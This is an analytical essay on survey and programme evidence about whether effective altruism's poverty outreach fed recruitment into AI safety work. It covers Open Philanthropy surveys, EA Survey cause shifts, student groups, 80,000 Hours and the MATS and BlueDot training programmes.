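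Among the influences that can be classed as AI or poverty, more of the leading ones came from the AI side. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were among the top seven, and LessWrong was in the group behind them. Singer was the only one from the poverty side in either group. By contrast, GiveWell was one of the four most cited influences in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which was open to effective altruists in general. GiveWell evidently mattered much less, at least directly, to the people Open Philanthropy considered most promising for work on existential risk than to the movement as a whole.

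The poverty side looks somewhat stronger in accounts of how people first heard of the ideas. Rose read each respondent's account and tagged the source. Personal contact was the most common, though no single person had introduced more than two respondents. About twice as many people had come through Giving What We Can as through *Wait But Why*, a popular blog with a long post on superintelligence. More had come through university and school classes, nearly all in philosophy, than through Bostrom's works, which surprised Rose. But the share who had come through LessWrong or Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction was larger than in the open community survey.

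This count probably understates Singer's influence. Open Philanthropy credited him only for work that mentioned effective altruism. If someone read his 1972 essay on famine and discovered the movement years later, Open Philanthropy counted them under whatever had led them to it.

A person's first contact may also have been necessary even if it doesn't seem important to them afterwards. A teenager might look up GiveWell, join a student group because of it, and attend a workshop on AI three years later. If asked for the four biggest influences on their career, they could easily name the group and the workshop but not GiveWell. Poverty outreach is supposed to produce AI safety researchers in roughly this way, and a list of top factors would tend to leave out the first step.

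Thirteen respondents, or 6%, described finding two sets of ideas independently. Some had found LessWrong and GiveWell separately and learned only later that they were connected. More often, respondents had found effective altruism separately from either rationality or Bostrom's work. Rose had not asked about this and thought the true share was probably much higher.

People who found Bostrom without any help from effective altruism are the survey's closest evidence on who would have come to AI safety anyway. They already had a way into the field, so they are less likely to be counterfactual recruits. Still, some of them may have needed both Bostrom and effective altruism. Reading about superintelligence can leave a person worried but unsure what to do next, and a career adviser or a group of friends may help them work that out.

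### The people who were not there to answer

Rose acknowledged survivorship bias, writing that the survey was "primarily data about success stories". It has very little on people who started toward this work and gave up, or who might have started under different conditions. Rose noted that the respondents would not include anyone the community had completely repelled, though they might include people it had partly repelled.

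In the previous section's invented example, a survey of the 300 people who moved to AI safety would get the same answers in the positive case and the negative one. A higher response rate or better questions wouldn't help, because the people who account for the difference between the two cases are not in the sample.

The other unknown in the formula is the share of recruits who would not have come otherwise. Open Philanthropy asked respondents whether another event would have had a similar effect if a given factor had been missing, but none of the four measures uses the answers. A high score for 80,000 Hours shows that many people thought it had helped them, and they could all be right even if most of them would have ended up in the same jobs without it.

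Respondents rated their satisfaction with the effective altruism community at about 7.5 out of 10 on average. This isn't very reassuring for the same reason, since most people who would have given it a 2 had already had years to leave, and the funder's advisers were unlikely to recommend them.

### Memory, and the sponsor's interest

People are also not very good at identifying what influenced them. Local and student groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours when respondents answered freely, but fell to fourth or seventh, depending on the measure, when respondents worked from the list. Rose looked closely at 50 respondents and found that about a fifth contradicted themselves by including one item among their top four factors, then passing over it on the list in favour of another they had not included. Rose suspected that people who are asked whether an organisation helped them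 sometimes answer whether they like it instead.

Respondents also said, on average, that the best age for them to first hear of these ideas would have been 16, four years earlier than they typically did. Open Philanthropy took this as some support for outreach in high schools, but warned that people might want to look like ideal effective altruists who had always been sympathetic, or might misremember what they used to believe. Such errors of memory could also make the influence of effective altruism seem larger than it was.

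Open Philanthropy, which sponsored the survey, also funded some of the organisations on the list and knew who had given each answer. It ranked first or second when respondents worked from the list, but 13th or 15th when they answered freely. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore its ranking. Some respondents may reasonably have credited it for the other groups it funded, but people also tend to be polite to a funder who might support their work.

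Some of the advisers who chose the respondents worked for organisations on the list, and leaders of several of those organisations commented on the questionnaire. Outsiders can't redo the analysis because Rose published only some of the scores, mainly to avoid publicly ranking organisations on such uncertain evidence.

None of this suggests to me that the results were slanted on purpose. A funder that uses a survey to decide where its money goes has good reason to want honest answers, and respondents spent around three hours giving them. But while the survey's design suits comparing one outreach programme with another, it is a poor way to learn whether the benefits of outreach as a whole outweighed the loss of the people it put off.

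### The 2023 follow-up

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023, with 329 respondents. Asya Bergal, who works on the funder's grants for bringing people into the field, published some of the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). The table compares them with the 2020 results for the same influences. The 2023 figures are the share of respondents who named an item among their top four influences without being shown a list.

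| Influence | Standing in 2020 | Named in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | Leading, together with local groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | Leading | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | Leading, as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | Leading | 11% |
| MacAskill's writing | Not in the top two groups | 5% |
| Singer's writing | Leading | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | Leading | 4% |
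| LessWrong | Second group | 4% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Leading | 3% |

The names people gave had hardly changed. Among the influences that can be assigned to either side, the AI side still looked stronger. Yudkowsky's writing was named by 37 people, compared with 14 for Singer's. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and LessWrong together got 61 mentions, while Singer and MacAskill got 31, and much of MacAskill's writing by then was about the long-term future. GiveWell and Giving What We Can don't appear in Bergal's full table, which lists items with five or more mentions.

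The figure for university groups is harder to interpret than in 2020, because by this time some universities had groups devoted to AI safety. Bergal's post also includes the stories of nine people in the field. Three of them, Max Nadeau, Adam Kaufman and Gabriel Wu, credit the AI safety community at Harvard. Nadeau and Kaufman had worried about advanced AI before university, and a student group helped them act on that worry. Neither story involves malaria nets or an argument about the best way to give.

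Other accounts fit the broader route better. Aric Floyd found GiveWell by searching online for the most effective charities, later joined an online student summit run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, and became convinced about AI at a workshop in 2022. Ryan Kidd, who now directs the MATS fellowship, helped run an effective altruism group in Queensland and moved from climate activism to nuclear winter and then to AI. Neel Nanda had expected to go into finance, and credits his change of direction partly to the Cambridge group and a call with 80,000 Hours. But Nanda had already found LessWrong at 14, and Kidd had read it in high school.

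Bergal chose these people and says they are partly cherry-picked, but their accounts are still useful because some of them say what they think would have happened otherwise. Catherine Brewer, who came through 80,000 Hours and the Oxford group, guessed that having friends there who already thought about AI safety brought forward the decision to take it seriously by about six months, which then led to a summer fellowship. Julian Hazell, one of Bergal's colleagues, would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but thinks a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. Under the formula in the previous section, such people count as no gain. That is too harsh in a field that may have little time, although gaining six months of someone's career is worth far less than gaining the whole career.

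In Bergal's survey, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. Bergal warns that the team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do this kind of outreach, and that a survey from their funder may have brought such organisations to mind. If a funder finds respondents partly through its own grantees, many of those respondents will credit the grantees. 80,000 Hours uses the number less carefully, reporting that over 60% of several hundred people "in the field" cited a specific field-building project, to support its view that AI safety would have grown much less without such projects. 80,000 Hours receives money from Bergal's team and came second in the table.

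80,000 Hours admits that people who never get involved are hard to survey. It thinks few people give up on AI safety after one bad impression, but gives no figures.

### Surveys of safety researchers since then

Most of the influence reported in the 2023 survey dates from 2020 to 2022. Bergal believes that many more of the people now doing important safety work came in through effective altruism before 2023, and that newcomers today more often encounter AI safety directly. This is plausible, and Bergal sees many applications for funding, but it is an impression. Later surveys of researchers have mostly covered other topics.

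The largest of these surveys came from AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, meaning research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through a post on LessWrong. It covers their personality, morals, politics and views of the field, but not how they got into it.

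AE Studio also surveyed about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. Its *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports several differences between them and the alignment researchers. About 80% of the effective altruists called themselves politically progressive to some extent, compared with 55% of the researchers. Men outnumbered women by two to one among the effective altruists and nine to one among the researchers. The effective altruists put more moral weight on compassion and less on liberty than the researchers did. In their written answers, researchers tended to describe themselves as more technical and more practical than the typical effective altruist or rationalist.

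So alignment researchers were not a random sample of effective altruists. They could still have come from the movement, since a technical field will attract its programmers more readily than its aid workers, and programmers are mostly men. One reader asked how the company had dealt with people who belonged to both groups, and it replied that some overlap was unavoidable. Recruiting on LessWrong also misses researchers who don't read the site, who are the most likely to have entered the field some other way.

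A much smaller survey covered effective altruism directly. In 2023, Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, helped send it to 54 AI safety experts before a meeting of the movement's leaders, and 19 replied. Most of those who answered the relevant question thought that, among equally talented people, contact with effective altruism improved their safety work. They mentioned good reasoning, sensible priorities and a willingness to take the risks seriously, but also drawbacks, including an air of cultishness and a tendency to steer promising researchers into abstract or unproductive work. The respondents were also asked how people outside the movement who do important safety work see it. Equal numbers said favourably and unfavourably, and several said neutrally.

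This is some evidence about the quality of recruits, which the larger surveys barely cover. But it comes from a few people, and Justen and colleagues pointed out that their employer was less likely to know experts who think effective altruism makes safety work worse.

More recent academic surveys have had other purposes. The background questions in *Studying People to Study AI*, a 2026 survey of researchers in AI safety and ethics, cover respondents' research area, collaborators and years of work on AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) has a sample closer to the people the funder's surveys miss, since its 111 respondents include academics and industry engineers as well as safety researchers. Its author wanted to know which arguments for AI safety persuade such people and what they object to. The stated aims did not include finding out whether effective altruism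 had attracted them or put them off.

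## How effective altruists' priorities moved from poverty to AI

Open Philanthropy surveyed a few hundred people selected as promising, while the EA Survey is open to anyone who considers themselves an effective altruist, including people who never work on AI. Rethink Priorities now runs the EA Survey, which began in 2014 and has asked people to rate causes on much the same scale since 2015. That makes it the best test of whether people who join because of causes like malaria nets later shift toward AI risk.

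### How many people switched

The most detailed figures come from Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*. Of the 1,944 people who answered a question about whether they had put a different cause first when they joined the movement, 42% said they had. Among these switchers, 57% had started with global poverty and 11% with climate change. About 54% of the switchers chose the long-term future (including existential risk) when another question made them pick between that, global poverty, animal welfare, "meta" work such as building the movement, and "other".

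It is tempting to conclude that most switchers moved from poverty to the long-term future. But the 57% who left poverty and the 54% who chose the long-term future could be largely different people. The two percentages have slightly different bases, because not every switcher named their old cause. If we ignore that and apply both to the same 100 switchers, the overlap could be small or large:

| Per 100 switchers | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
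|---|---|---|
| Poverty to the long-term future | 11 | 54 |
| Poverty to something else | 46 | 3 |
| Another cause to the long-term future | 43 | 0 |
| Another cause to something else | 0 | 43 |

Of every 100 switchers, at least 11 must be in both groups, because 57 and 54 add up to 111. At most 54 can be in both, because that is the size of the smaller group. Switchers were 42% of those who answered, so between 5% and 23% of the whole sample, or roughly 90 to 440 people, moved from poverty to the long-term future.

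The published totals can't narrow this range, because both columns of the table add up to the same totals. That would require a count for each pair of old and new causes. Rethink Priorities showed these pairs in flow charts and described the main patterns in words, which helps a little.

In one chart, where respondents had to choose between broad causes, the long-term future was the most common choice among switchers, whatever cause they had started with. But with five options, the most common one needs only slightly more than 20% of the responses. That would be about 11 of the 57 former poverty supporters, the same minimum as before. If hardly any of them chose poverty again or "other", only three options remain, and the most common one needs more than a third. The minimum then rises to 19 of every 100 switchers, or 8% of the sample.

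The other chart, which is more informative about AI, covers 572 switchers who named their old cause and gave only one cause top priority in 2019. Among those who had started with poverty, AI was the most common new priority, but well under half chose it, and the rest were spread across many causes. If fewer than half of the people who left poverty moved to AI, those who did made up less than 29% of switchers and less than 12% of the sample.

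The upper limit for AI is therefore about half that for the long-term future, a category that includes much more than AI. Of the respondents who called climate change a top priority, 46% chose the long-term future when they had to pick one broad cause. Someone who had switched from malaria to carbon emissions could therefore appear to have moved to existential risk.

About 41% of the sample chose the long-term future. Of these people, 55% had switched causes and 45% had not. Given the range above, former poverty supporters could have made up anywhere from about a tenth to just over half of everyone who chose the long-term future. Some of the 45% who had not switched may still owe their interest in AI to the movement, because by 2019 a student could hear about effective altruism and AI risk in the same evening and then truthfully report never having changed cause.

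There was much less movement toward poverty. Of those who chose it in 2019, 84% had put the same cause first all along.

### The same people two years apart

The 2019 figures depend on people remembering what they used to think. Hurford and Barnett (2017) avoided this by matching the responses of 184 people who took both the 2015 and 2017 surveys. They counted how many people had begun to rate a cause as a top or near-top priority and subtracted the number who had stopped.

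| Cause | Began to rate it highly | Stopped | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 36 | 7 | +29 |
| Global poverty | 9 | 17 | −8 |

AI had the largest net gain of any cause. Other far-future work gained 14, and politics lost 13, more than poverty did.

Most of AI's new supporters did not switch from poverty. Only 17 of the 184 people stopped rating poverty highly, so at least 19 of the 36 who started rating AI highly either still rated poverty highly or had never done so. First place changed more, with 35 people moving poverty out of it and 11 moving poverty in. For AI, 24 moved it in and 13 moved it out. At most 24 of the 184 people, or 13%, therefore went from putting poverty first to putting AI first, which is close to the upper limit from the 2019 data.

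The panel shows that some people changed their minds, because it follows the same 184 people, so the change in their answers can't come from others joining or leaving. However, the panel is small and leaves out anyone who had lost interest by 2017.

### How AI drew level

In the 2018 survey, 65% of respondents rated global poverty a top or near-top priority. In 2019, 62% did, and between 44% and 49% rated AI risk that highly. In the 2024 survey, the latest with published results on causes, about 70% gave each cause one of the two highest ratings, while 35% gave AI risk the highest rating and 30% gave it to global poverty.

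Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* describes global health and poverty as dominating the early surveys. They have lost that lead, but at least since 2019 they have kept their supporters. AI caught up mainly because many more people came to rate it highly, often alongside poverty. Support for animal welfare also grew.

The most engaged effective altruists favour AI more strongly than others do. Those who call themselves highly engaged have typically attended a conference, organised a group or taken a job in the movement. In 2024 they wanted to give 39% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 30% to helping people in the near term. Less engaged respondents wanted to give 30% to longtermist causes and 46% to near-term help.

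The 2022 survey found a similar divide. David Moss, who leads Rethink Priorities' survey work, reports that 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, while 13% gave it only to near-term causes such as global poverty. Among less engaged respondents, 31% gave it only to near-term causes and 26% only to longtermist ones. Even people who had taken Giving What We Can's pledge leaned more toward longtermist causes than other respondents did.

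This could be because people come to prefer AI as they spend time in the movement, or because the movement's institutions favour AI and give people who agree with them the jobs and conference places that count as engagement. Moss guesses that much of the pull toward longtermist causes comes from the views of the movement's leading figures, partly independent of the money they control. If so, people may have changed their minds as much because of whom they listened to as because of the arguments.

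### Which way in goes with which cause

People who joined effective altruism through poverty organisations tended to keep prioritising poverty. In 2019, those who credited Giving What We Can with getting them involved were 10 percentage points more likely than others to choose global poverty as their one cause, with other differences held constant. Those who credited The Life You Can Save were 16 points more likely. Members of LessWrong were 20 points more likely than non-members to choose the long-term future, and people who had received career coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 points more likely.

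The *EA Survey 2018 Series* had found much the same. It also found that people who got involved through personal contacts were more likely to put AI first and less likely to put poverty first. A friend can bring up AI in the first conversation, but someone who finds a poverty charity's website may not hear about AI for months.

These patterns are real but weak. The 2019 model explained only about 15% of the differences in people's choice of cause, even with diet, gender and many other factors included. How someone came into effective altruism is therefore a fairly weak predictor of which cause they will support. LessWrong membership is also a poor guide to where people started, since some join the site after becoming interested in AI.

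According to a companion report on the *EA Survey 2019*, 14% of respondents first heard of the movement from someone they knew, and about 10% each from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours. Of the comments explaining how people first heard of it, 17.6% mentioned Singer, often because of a book, a TED talk or a university course. Singer's place in Open Philanthropy's surveys would suggest a smaller role for poverty outreach.

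GiveWell and Giving What We Can mattered more in getting people involved in effective altruism than in introducing them to it. Only 2.5% had first heard of the movement from Giving What We Can, but 25% said it was important in getting them involved. About 42% said the same of GiveWell, and only 80,000 Hours ranked higher, at just under half. An interest in effective giving was therefore part of why many people joined, even if they had first heard of the movement elsewhere.

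Sleegers and Moss found in the *EA Survey 2022* that GiveWell, Giving What We Can and The Life You Can Save had become less common ways for people to first hear of effective altruism. LessWrong, the main route on the AI side, had also become less common, after introducing 39% of respondents in the 2014 survey. 80,000 Hours, personal contacts, podcasts and student groups had become more common. In the 2022 survey, 58% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved.

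Many people find 80,000 Hours without looking for either poverty or AI. Of those who first heard of effective altruism there and gave details in 2019, 23% had been searching for something like "careers that do the most good". They wanted to be useful but had not settled on a problem, so not everyone started with global poverty.

The figures for 80,000 Hours are somewhat inflated because it helps publicise the survey and referred a quarter of respondents in 2020. When Rethink Priorities excluded all of them, the share who had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours fell from 12.8% to about 8%, and the share who called the organisation important fell from about half to 45%. The true figures are probably in between, since people who found the movement through 80,000 Hours are also likely to get the survey from it.

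The survey may undercount people who came through GiveWell. In a discussion of the 2022 results, one of the survey's analysts said that the number of respondents who came through GiveWell had held roughly steady, so its falling share partly reflects growth in other sources. Some readers suspected that GiveWell's donors no longer felt close enough to the movement to see the survey or fill it out. If they are right, the survey is increasingly missing people who joined because of poverty and still focus on it, and its sample will look more interested in AI than the people who first joined.

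Few of these figures show whether the poverty work was necessary to bring anyone in. The closest evidence comes from a supplementary survey by Rethink Priorities in the winter of 2023–24, which asked about 600 people whether they would still have got involved if the movement had not done much on the cause that interested them most at the time. Of these, 57% thought it at least probable that they would have, and 32% thought it more likely that they would not. The published results don't separate people who came for poverty from people who came for AI or animals. If the same shares hold for those who started with poverty and moved to AI, a movement without poverty work would have lost about a third of them, though people are poor judges of what they would have done.

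### Changed minds, departures or new arrivals

The movement's priorities could have shifted toward AI even if nobody had changed their mind. In a group of 100 people where 60 put poverty first and 20 put AI first, AI's share rises from 20% to 29% if half of the poverty supporters leave. It also rises if new members join who already put AI first.

Some evidence suggests that people have left the movement. Rethink Priorities asked people in 2019 whether their interest in effective altruism had grown or shrunk over the past year, and 18% said it had shrunk. Of these, 12% cited a mismatch between their preferred causes and the movement's, the second most common reason after being too busy. In later research that Moss describes, 16% of dissatisfied respondents complained of too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism.

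These people were still answering surveys, so they had not fully left. An analyst on the 2018 survey knew many people who talked about leaving because the movement favoured long-term causes, but nobody who had done so. This is weak evidence at best that few people left, because those who leave tend to lose touch. In 2022, respondents who favoured longtermist causes said they were more likely to stay than those who favoured near-term causes did. Departures have probably helped AI's share to grow, but nobody has measured by how much.

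Newcomers' preferences vary from year to year. Hurford and Barnett found that in 2017, people who had first heard of effective altruism since 2014 rated poverty higher than veterans did. This fits the idea that people start with poverty and later move to other causes. But in the 2015 survey, newcomers had rated poverty lower than veterans did. The 2017 gap may therefore only reflect the arrival of a group more concerned with poverty, and Hurford and Barnett did not endorse either explanation.

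Moss notes that the share of respondents who were highly engaged also rose, from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022, which would have raised AI's average rating even if nobody had changed their mind. But support for AI rose among both the more and the less engaged, so the change in the sample can't be the whole explanation.

The best-supported explanation for the shift is that individual effective altruists changed their minds, since the panel and the 2019 question both record people who switched. This was probably the largest single cause up to 2019. It is harder to say what has happened since, because people who already worried about AI had more reason to join and people who cared only about poverty had more reason to leave.

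### Rating AI highly and working on it

The survey asks what the movement should prioritise, and people can change their answer without changing what they do. A doctor who gives 10% to malaria charities but now considers AI the more important problem counts as a switcher, as does a student who took a job on AI policy. Only the student has started working in the field.

Most respondents are closer to the doctor. Only 10% of those who took the 2019 survey worked at an effective altruist organisation. If fewer than 12% of the sample had moved from poverty to AI, that is at most about 230 people, and if a tenth of them worked at these organisations, that makes 23. This estimate is very rough. Highly engaged people were more likely to have switched, which would raise the number, and some worked at companies or universities, which the 10% leaves out. But many effective altruist organisations have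 nothing to do with AI.

Twenty-three people would be a trivial share of the movement, but AI safety had only a few dozen full-time workers in 2017. The true number may also be higher, because many effective altruists never took the survey. So people who moved from poverty to AI could have mattered a good deal to the early field, even though they were a small minority of effective altruists.

The 2018 survey is the only direct evidence linking careers to cause priorities. People who said they had changed career because of effective altruism rated AI higher than others did, and poverty and climate change lower. Some may have become convinced about AI and then looked for a job in it. Others may have changed jobs for another reason and then picked up their new colleagues' views. The survey doesn't record whether their views or their jobs changed first, or whether the new jobs were in AI.

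## What student groups, career advice and training programmes show

A student who joined effective altruism for its poverty work and later moved to AI safety might have entered the field just as readily if someone had simply invited them to a talk on AI. Surveys of the movement's members can't show whether this is true, because they leave out people who entered AI safety some other way. But some organisers have tried both recruiting through effective altruism and recruiting directly into AI safety. They call the direct approach field-building, meaning outreach, training and funding for that purpose.

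### Two kinds of student group

The fullest comparison is *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* ("CB" stands for community building), a mid-2023 account by an organiser who ran Stanford's effective altruism group and its Existential Risks Initiative, then spent a year helping to set up AI safety groups at MIT and around Boston. After similar amounts of outreach, MIT students sent in about five times as many applications for AI safety programmes as for effective altruism ones, and the gap was wider among applicants with relevant backgrounds. Around two dozen students with research experience or top results in international maths and science competitions took part in the AI safety programmes, compared with very few in the effective altruism ones.

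The organiser reported a similar pattern at Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge, with somewhat smaller gaps. A commenter from Carnegie Mellon had also seen a lot of interest in AI safety there, and little overlap between the people who attended AI safety events and those who attended effective altruism events. If that is typical, most students who came to AI safety events would not have come to effective altruism ones.

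Graduate students and professors also responded much better to the AI safety groups. The organiser thinks this is because these groups concentrate on the subject itself, which appeals to people who already know something about it. Members gain knowledge and skills that help their careers whether or not they share the group's ethics. The people running a group have to understand the subject too, which screens some of them out and makes it easier for the rest to move into research later. Paying student organisers and renting offices also looks less odd for a technical group than for one that does so in the name of charity.

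The organiser also believed that many, perhaps most, of the people already working full-time on existential risk from AI were not motivated mainly by concern for humanity at large. A group that opens with that concern may therefore lose people who would have been willing to do the work.

The AI safety group received five times as many applications as the effective altruism group, but it may not have added five times as many people to the field. The effective altruism group would add as many if each of its applicants were five times as likely to end up in AI safety because of the group. That is possible if AI safety groups mostly attract students who were already heading there, as one commenter suspected. If half of the AI safety group's recruits would have entered the field anyway, this could make up at most a factor of two, even if none of the effective altruism group's recruits would have.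 If nine in ten of the AI safety group's recruits would have entered anyway, it could make up a factor of ten. The organiser couldn't say which was closer to the truth, because the AI safety groups were too new for anyone to know where their members would end up.

The timing also favoured AI, because FTX collapsed and ChatGPT came out in November 2022, in the middle of the academic year the organiser was describing. Nobody seems to have published a later comparison of this kind, or a count of AI safety student groups in 2025 or 2026.

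### The organiser's doubts

The organiser wanted more resources to go to AI safety groups but listed several reasons for caution, one of which directly supports the broad approach. The organiser's impression was that many of the people they expected to achieve the most had found effective altruism first and switched to AI later, and would not have joined an AI safety group at the start. The organiser thought Open Philanthropy would know better, but the impression went against the organiser's own argument.

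The organiser also worried, like MacAskill, about whether people recruited by alarm about AI would stay committed. One commenter added that nobody yet knew whether AI safety groups would keep people as effective altruism often does. The organiser had also found it slightly unnatural to promote careful reasoning in an AI group, where people expect to learn about AI.

The most serious problem is that some recruits may end up making AI more powerful, known as capabilities work. One commenter knew of people who had come through AI safety outreach, couldn't find a safety job or didn't want one, and went into capabilities instead. Another had heard participants in a safety research programme joke that they would have to do the same. One commenter guessed that capabilities contributions were between a tenth and a fiftieth of safety contributions, but said these numbers weren't to be trusted. Another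 thought even a tenth was too low. Someone who thinks capabilities work is harmful should count a recruit who goes into it as a loss. Effective altruism has the same problem, since some of its members have also gone to work at AI companies, but it is probably worse in a group that selects for technical talent and asks little about motives.

Effective altruism groups have their own weak point, which is that their members often would have done much the same without them. The Centre for Effective Altruism reported in its 2020 annual review on 145 members of groups it had funded. Its staff judged that 86 of them had taken significant action based on a good understanding of the movement's ideas. They then rated how much difference the group had made:

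| Effect of the group on the member | Members |
|---|---|
| Strong | 3 |
| Moderate | 19 |
| Weak | 64 |
| No significant action | 59 |

So the group made at least a moderate difference to 22 people, or 15%. The actions covered every cause, so probably fewer than 22 people went into AI safety because of their group. Student and local groups were among the most credited influences in Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, but these ratings suggest that people can sincerely credit a group that made rather little difference. However, the ratings are one funder's judgement of its own grants, and its staff thought the grants they made over the next two years were slightly more promising.

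### What 80,000 Hours asked its users

80,000 Hours has tried for more than a decade to measure whether its career advice makes a difference. 80,000 Hours (2014) asked users whether it had caused them to change their career plans significantly, and urged them to be "brutally honest". Of the 205 who answered, 66 (32%) said yes.

Staff then read what people had planned before and after. They counted a change if someone's chance of pursuing a particular mission, cause or next step had moved by at least 20 percentage points and 80,000 Hours had plausibly caused the shift. Someone whose chance of attending medical school rose from 55% to 75% would qualify without having applied anywhere. About 44% of those who had changed plans had already taken significant steps, such as starting a new job. Most of the others left the question blank or said it was too soon.

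Most of these changes may not have helped AI safety. More than a third of the people who changed plans intended to "earn to give", or take a well-paid job to donate. Going into finance to pay for malaria nets counted as much as going into AI research.

In 80,000 Hours' *We’ve caused 188 significant plan changes* (2015), 85 of 217 survey respondents said they had significantly changed their plans because of the organisation. Staff had already recorded 13 of the 85. They rejected 18 of the remaining 72, or a quarter, mostly because the answer was vague or described an intention to change later, which left 54 new cases.

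By 2020, staff at 80,000 Hours were separating ordinary plan changes from exceptional ones. In that year's review, they counted 188 changes that met their criteria and a net gain of 11 "top plan changes" (80,000 Hours, 2020). They also estimated that 2018 and 2019 had each produced fewer changes than 2017 despite a larger budget, perhaps because rapid growth up to 2017 had already reached the most receptive people.

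In the 2022 survey, 1,021 people said that 80,000 Hours had increased their impact. Staff counted 266 of them, or 26%, as having changed plans. This meant that they had taken a different job or graduate course, and that there was at least a 30% chance they wouldn't have done so without 80,000 Hours. That threshold is low enough that, if every case only just met it, about 80 of the 266 changes would not otherwise have happened. Staff considered 19 of the cases the most impressive and another 69 moderately impressive.

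The count of changed plans in the 80,000 Hours user survey is more useful than the percentage, which doesn't show that the organisation changes the plans of a quarter of its users. The survey was open to anyone who had used the service, took about 20 minutes and made every question optional, so people with something to report had more reason to finish it. 80,000 Hours also emailed it to people it had already recorded as changing plans and to people who had told staff that the organisation helped them get a job. However, it also invited some rejected applicants for career advice and some people who had complained.

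In a discussion of 80,000 Hours' two-year review, Brenton Mayer, who ran the organisation's impact evaluation for years, acknowledged the evaluation's limits. The most detailed measure relied on case studies that outsiders couldn't see. Results came years late, and staff disagreed with one another about how to rate a case, and sometimes with their own earlier ratings. Staff usually asked people the questions themselves, so some of the answers may have been too kind. Mayer also said the measure left out effects on anyone else, which would include people who heard the advice and decided to stay away from AI safety.

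### Advice for people already on the way

In 80,000 Hours' 2022 survey, 61% of respondents already knew of effective altruism when they came across the organisation. The share among all users is probably lower, because 80,000 Hours publicised the survey on the EA Forum and in effective altruist groups on Facebook and Reddit. The result still suggests that much of the organisation's work was helping people who were already interested find something to do. Respondents could name several pressing problems, and 59% named AI safety or policy, while 47% named poverty and health.

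80,000 Hours later spent $4.8 million over about two and a half years trying to reach people with no such connection, mostly through social media adverts and sponsored YouTube videos. It concluded in its review of 2023 to mid-2025 that the adverts were not attracting particularly promising users cheaply enough, and it cut the budget. Staff had noticed earlier that people who came through marketing were less inclined to use the advice. This is some evidence that friends and student groups can influence people in ways adverts can't. But it doesn't test direct recruitment into AI safety, because most of the money went on promoting career advice across many causes.

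Applications for one-to-one advice still rose from 909 in 2020 to 9,444 in 2024, when staff held 1,317 calls. The organisation has since shifted its focus to AI and does less to build the effective altruism community. The review gives no newer figure for the share of users who changed plans, so it can't show whether people who now come because of AI act on the advice as often as those who came through effective altruism.

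Hiring records give a rough idea of how much AI safety and related organisations depend on this network. In 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025, 45 organisations estimated that people who had applied through its job board made up about 21% of their top candidates. 80,000 Hours also suggests candidates to employers, and in August 2026 it reported that about half of the people hired in these searches had never been in its database. Some of them may have been effective altruists whom 80,000 Hours did not know. Even so, the field does not depend on one route in, since about half of these hires came from outside its best-known careers service.

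### Training programmes

The clearest sign of growth in direct recruitment is the number of people applying for training. The MATS fellowship pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. The table uses figures from MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

| Cohort | Completed applications | Share at doctoral level |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 20% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 24% |
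| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 27% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | 28% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | Incomplete |

Summer applications nearly doubled in two years. The doctoral share rose too, at least until 2026, when the published categories leave out about a quarter of applicants. That fits the Boston organiser's view that direct recruitment suits people with more training. The 2026 total includes many who had tried before: 569 of the applicants, or 26%, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

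MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 126 of the 2,203 unique applicants who applied in summer 2026 received offers. Applicants describe their motivation on the form, but the scoring formula for the largest track weights research skills at 50%, technical ability at 35% and soft skills at 15%. It gives no credit for a history of comparing charities. Mentors make the final choice and may have their own preferences.

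With more than 17 applicants for every offer, an extra applicant from an effective altruism group adds to the field only if they are better than the person they displace or find another way in after being rejected. In 2015, a safety institute with a handful of staff could gain a great deal from one more capable volunteer, but broad outreach now helps a programme like MATS only if it brings in unusually good applicants.

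In a 2024 survey of MATS's first four cohorts, 78% of the 72 respondents were doing alignment research, including 29% working independently. Only one worked on capabilities, but more than half of the alumni didn't answer, and someone who had moved to capabilities might well have skipped the survey. When scholars in the winter 2023–24 cohort were asked what they would have done without the programme, 21% named a technical job outside alignment and 24% named independent alignment research, so a fair number were already committed to the field before MATS accepted them.

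In a 2025 survey, 123 MATS alumni responded. They most often credited the programme with better research skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). These benefits help people who already want to work on AI safety. The survey's tables show at least 83% of each cohort working in AI safety organisations, while the accompanying text gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. Both figures are high, but the alumni who chose to respond were probably among the more successful.

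BlueDot Impact takes people at an earlier stage, mostly through short courses. It says it began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge and had 400 people on its first AI safety course in 2022. By its count, it trained 3,500 people in 2024 and had passed 10,000 by 2026, including those on its biosecurity courses. In a profile on a jobs site, BlueDot says hundreds of its graduates work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute. BlueDot doesn't say how many of them already worked there or would have been hired without the course.

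Neither MATS nor BlueDot appears to have published figures for 2025 or 2026 on how applicants heard of it or what share had a background in effective altruism. This is the most important gap in the evidence on direct recruitment. The published totals don't show whether, for example, 70% or 10% of MATS's 2,203 applicants came through effective altruism groups. At 70%, the direct route would be mainly a second stage of the older route through those groups, whereas at 10% the broader movement would hardly matter to recruitment any more.

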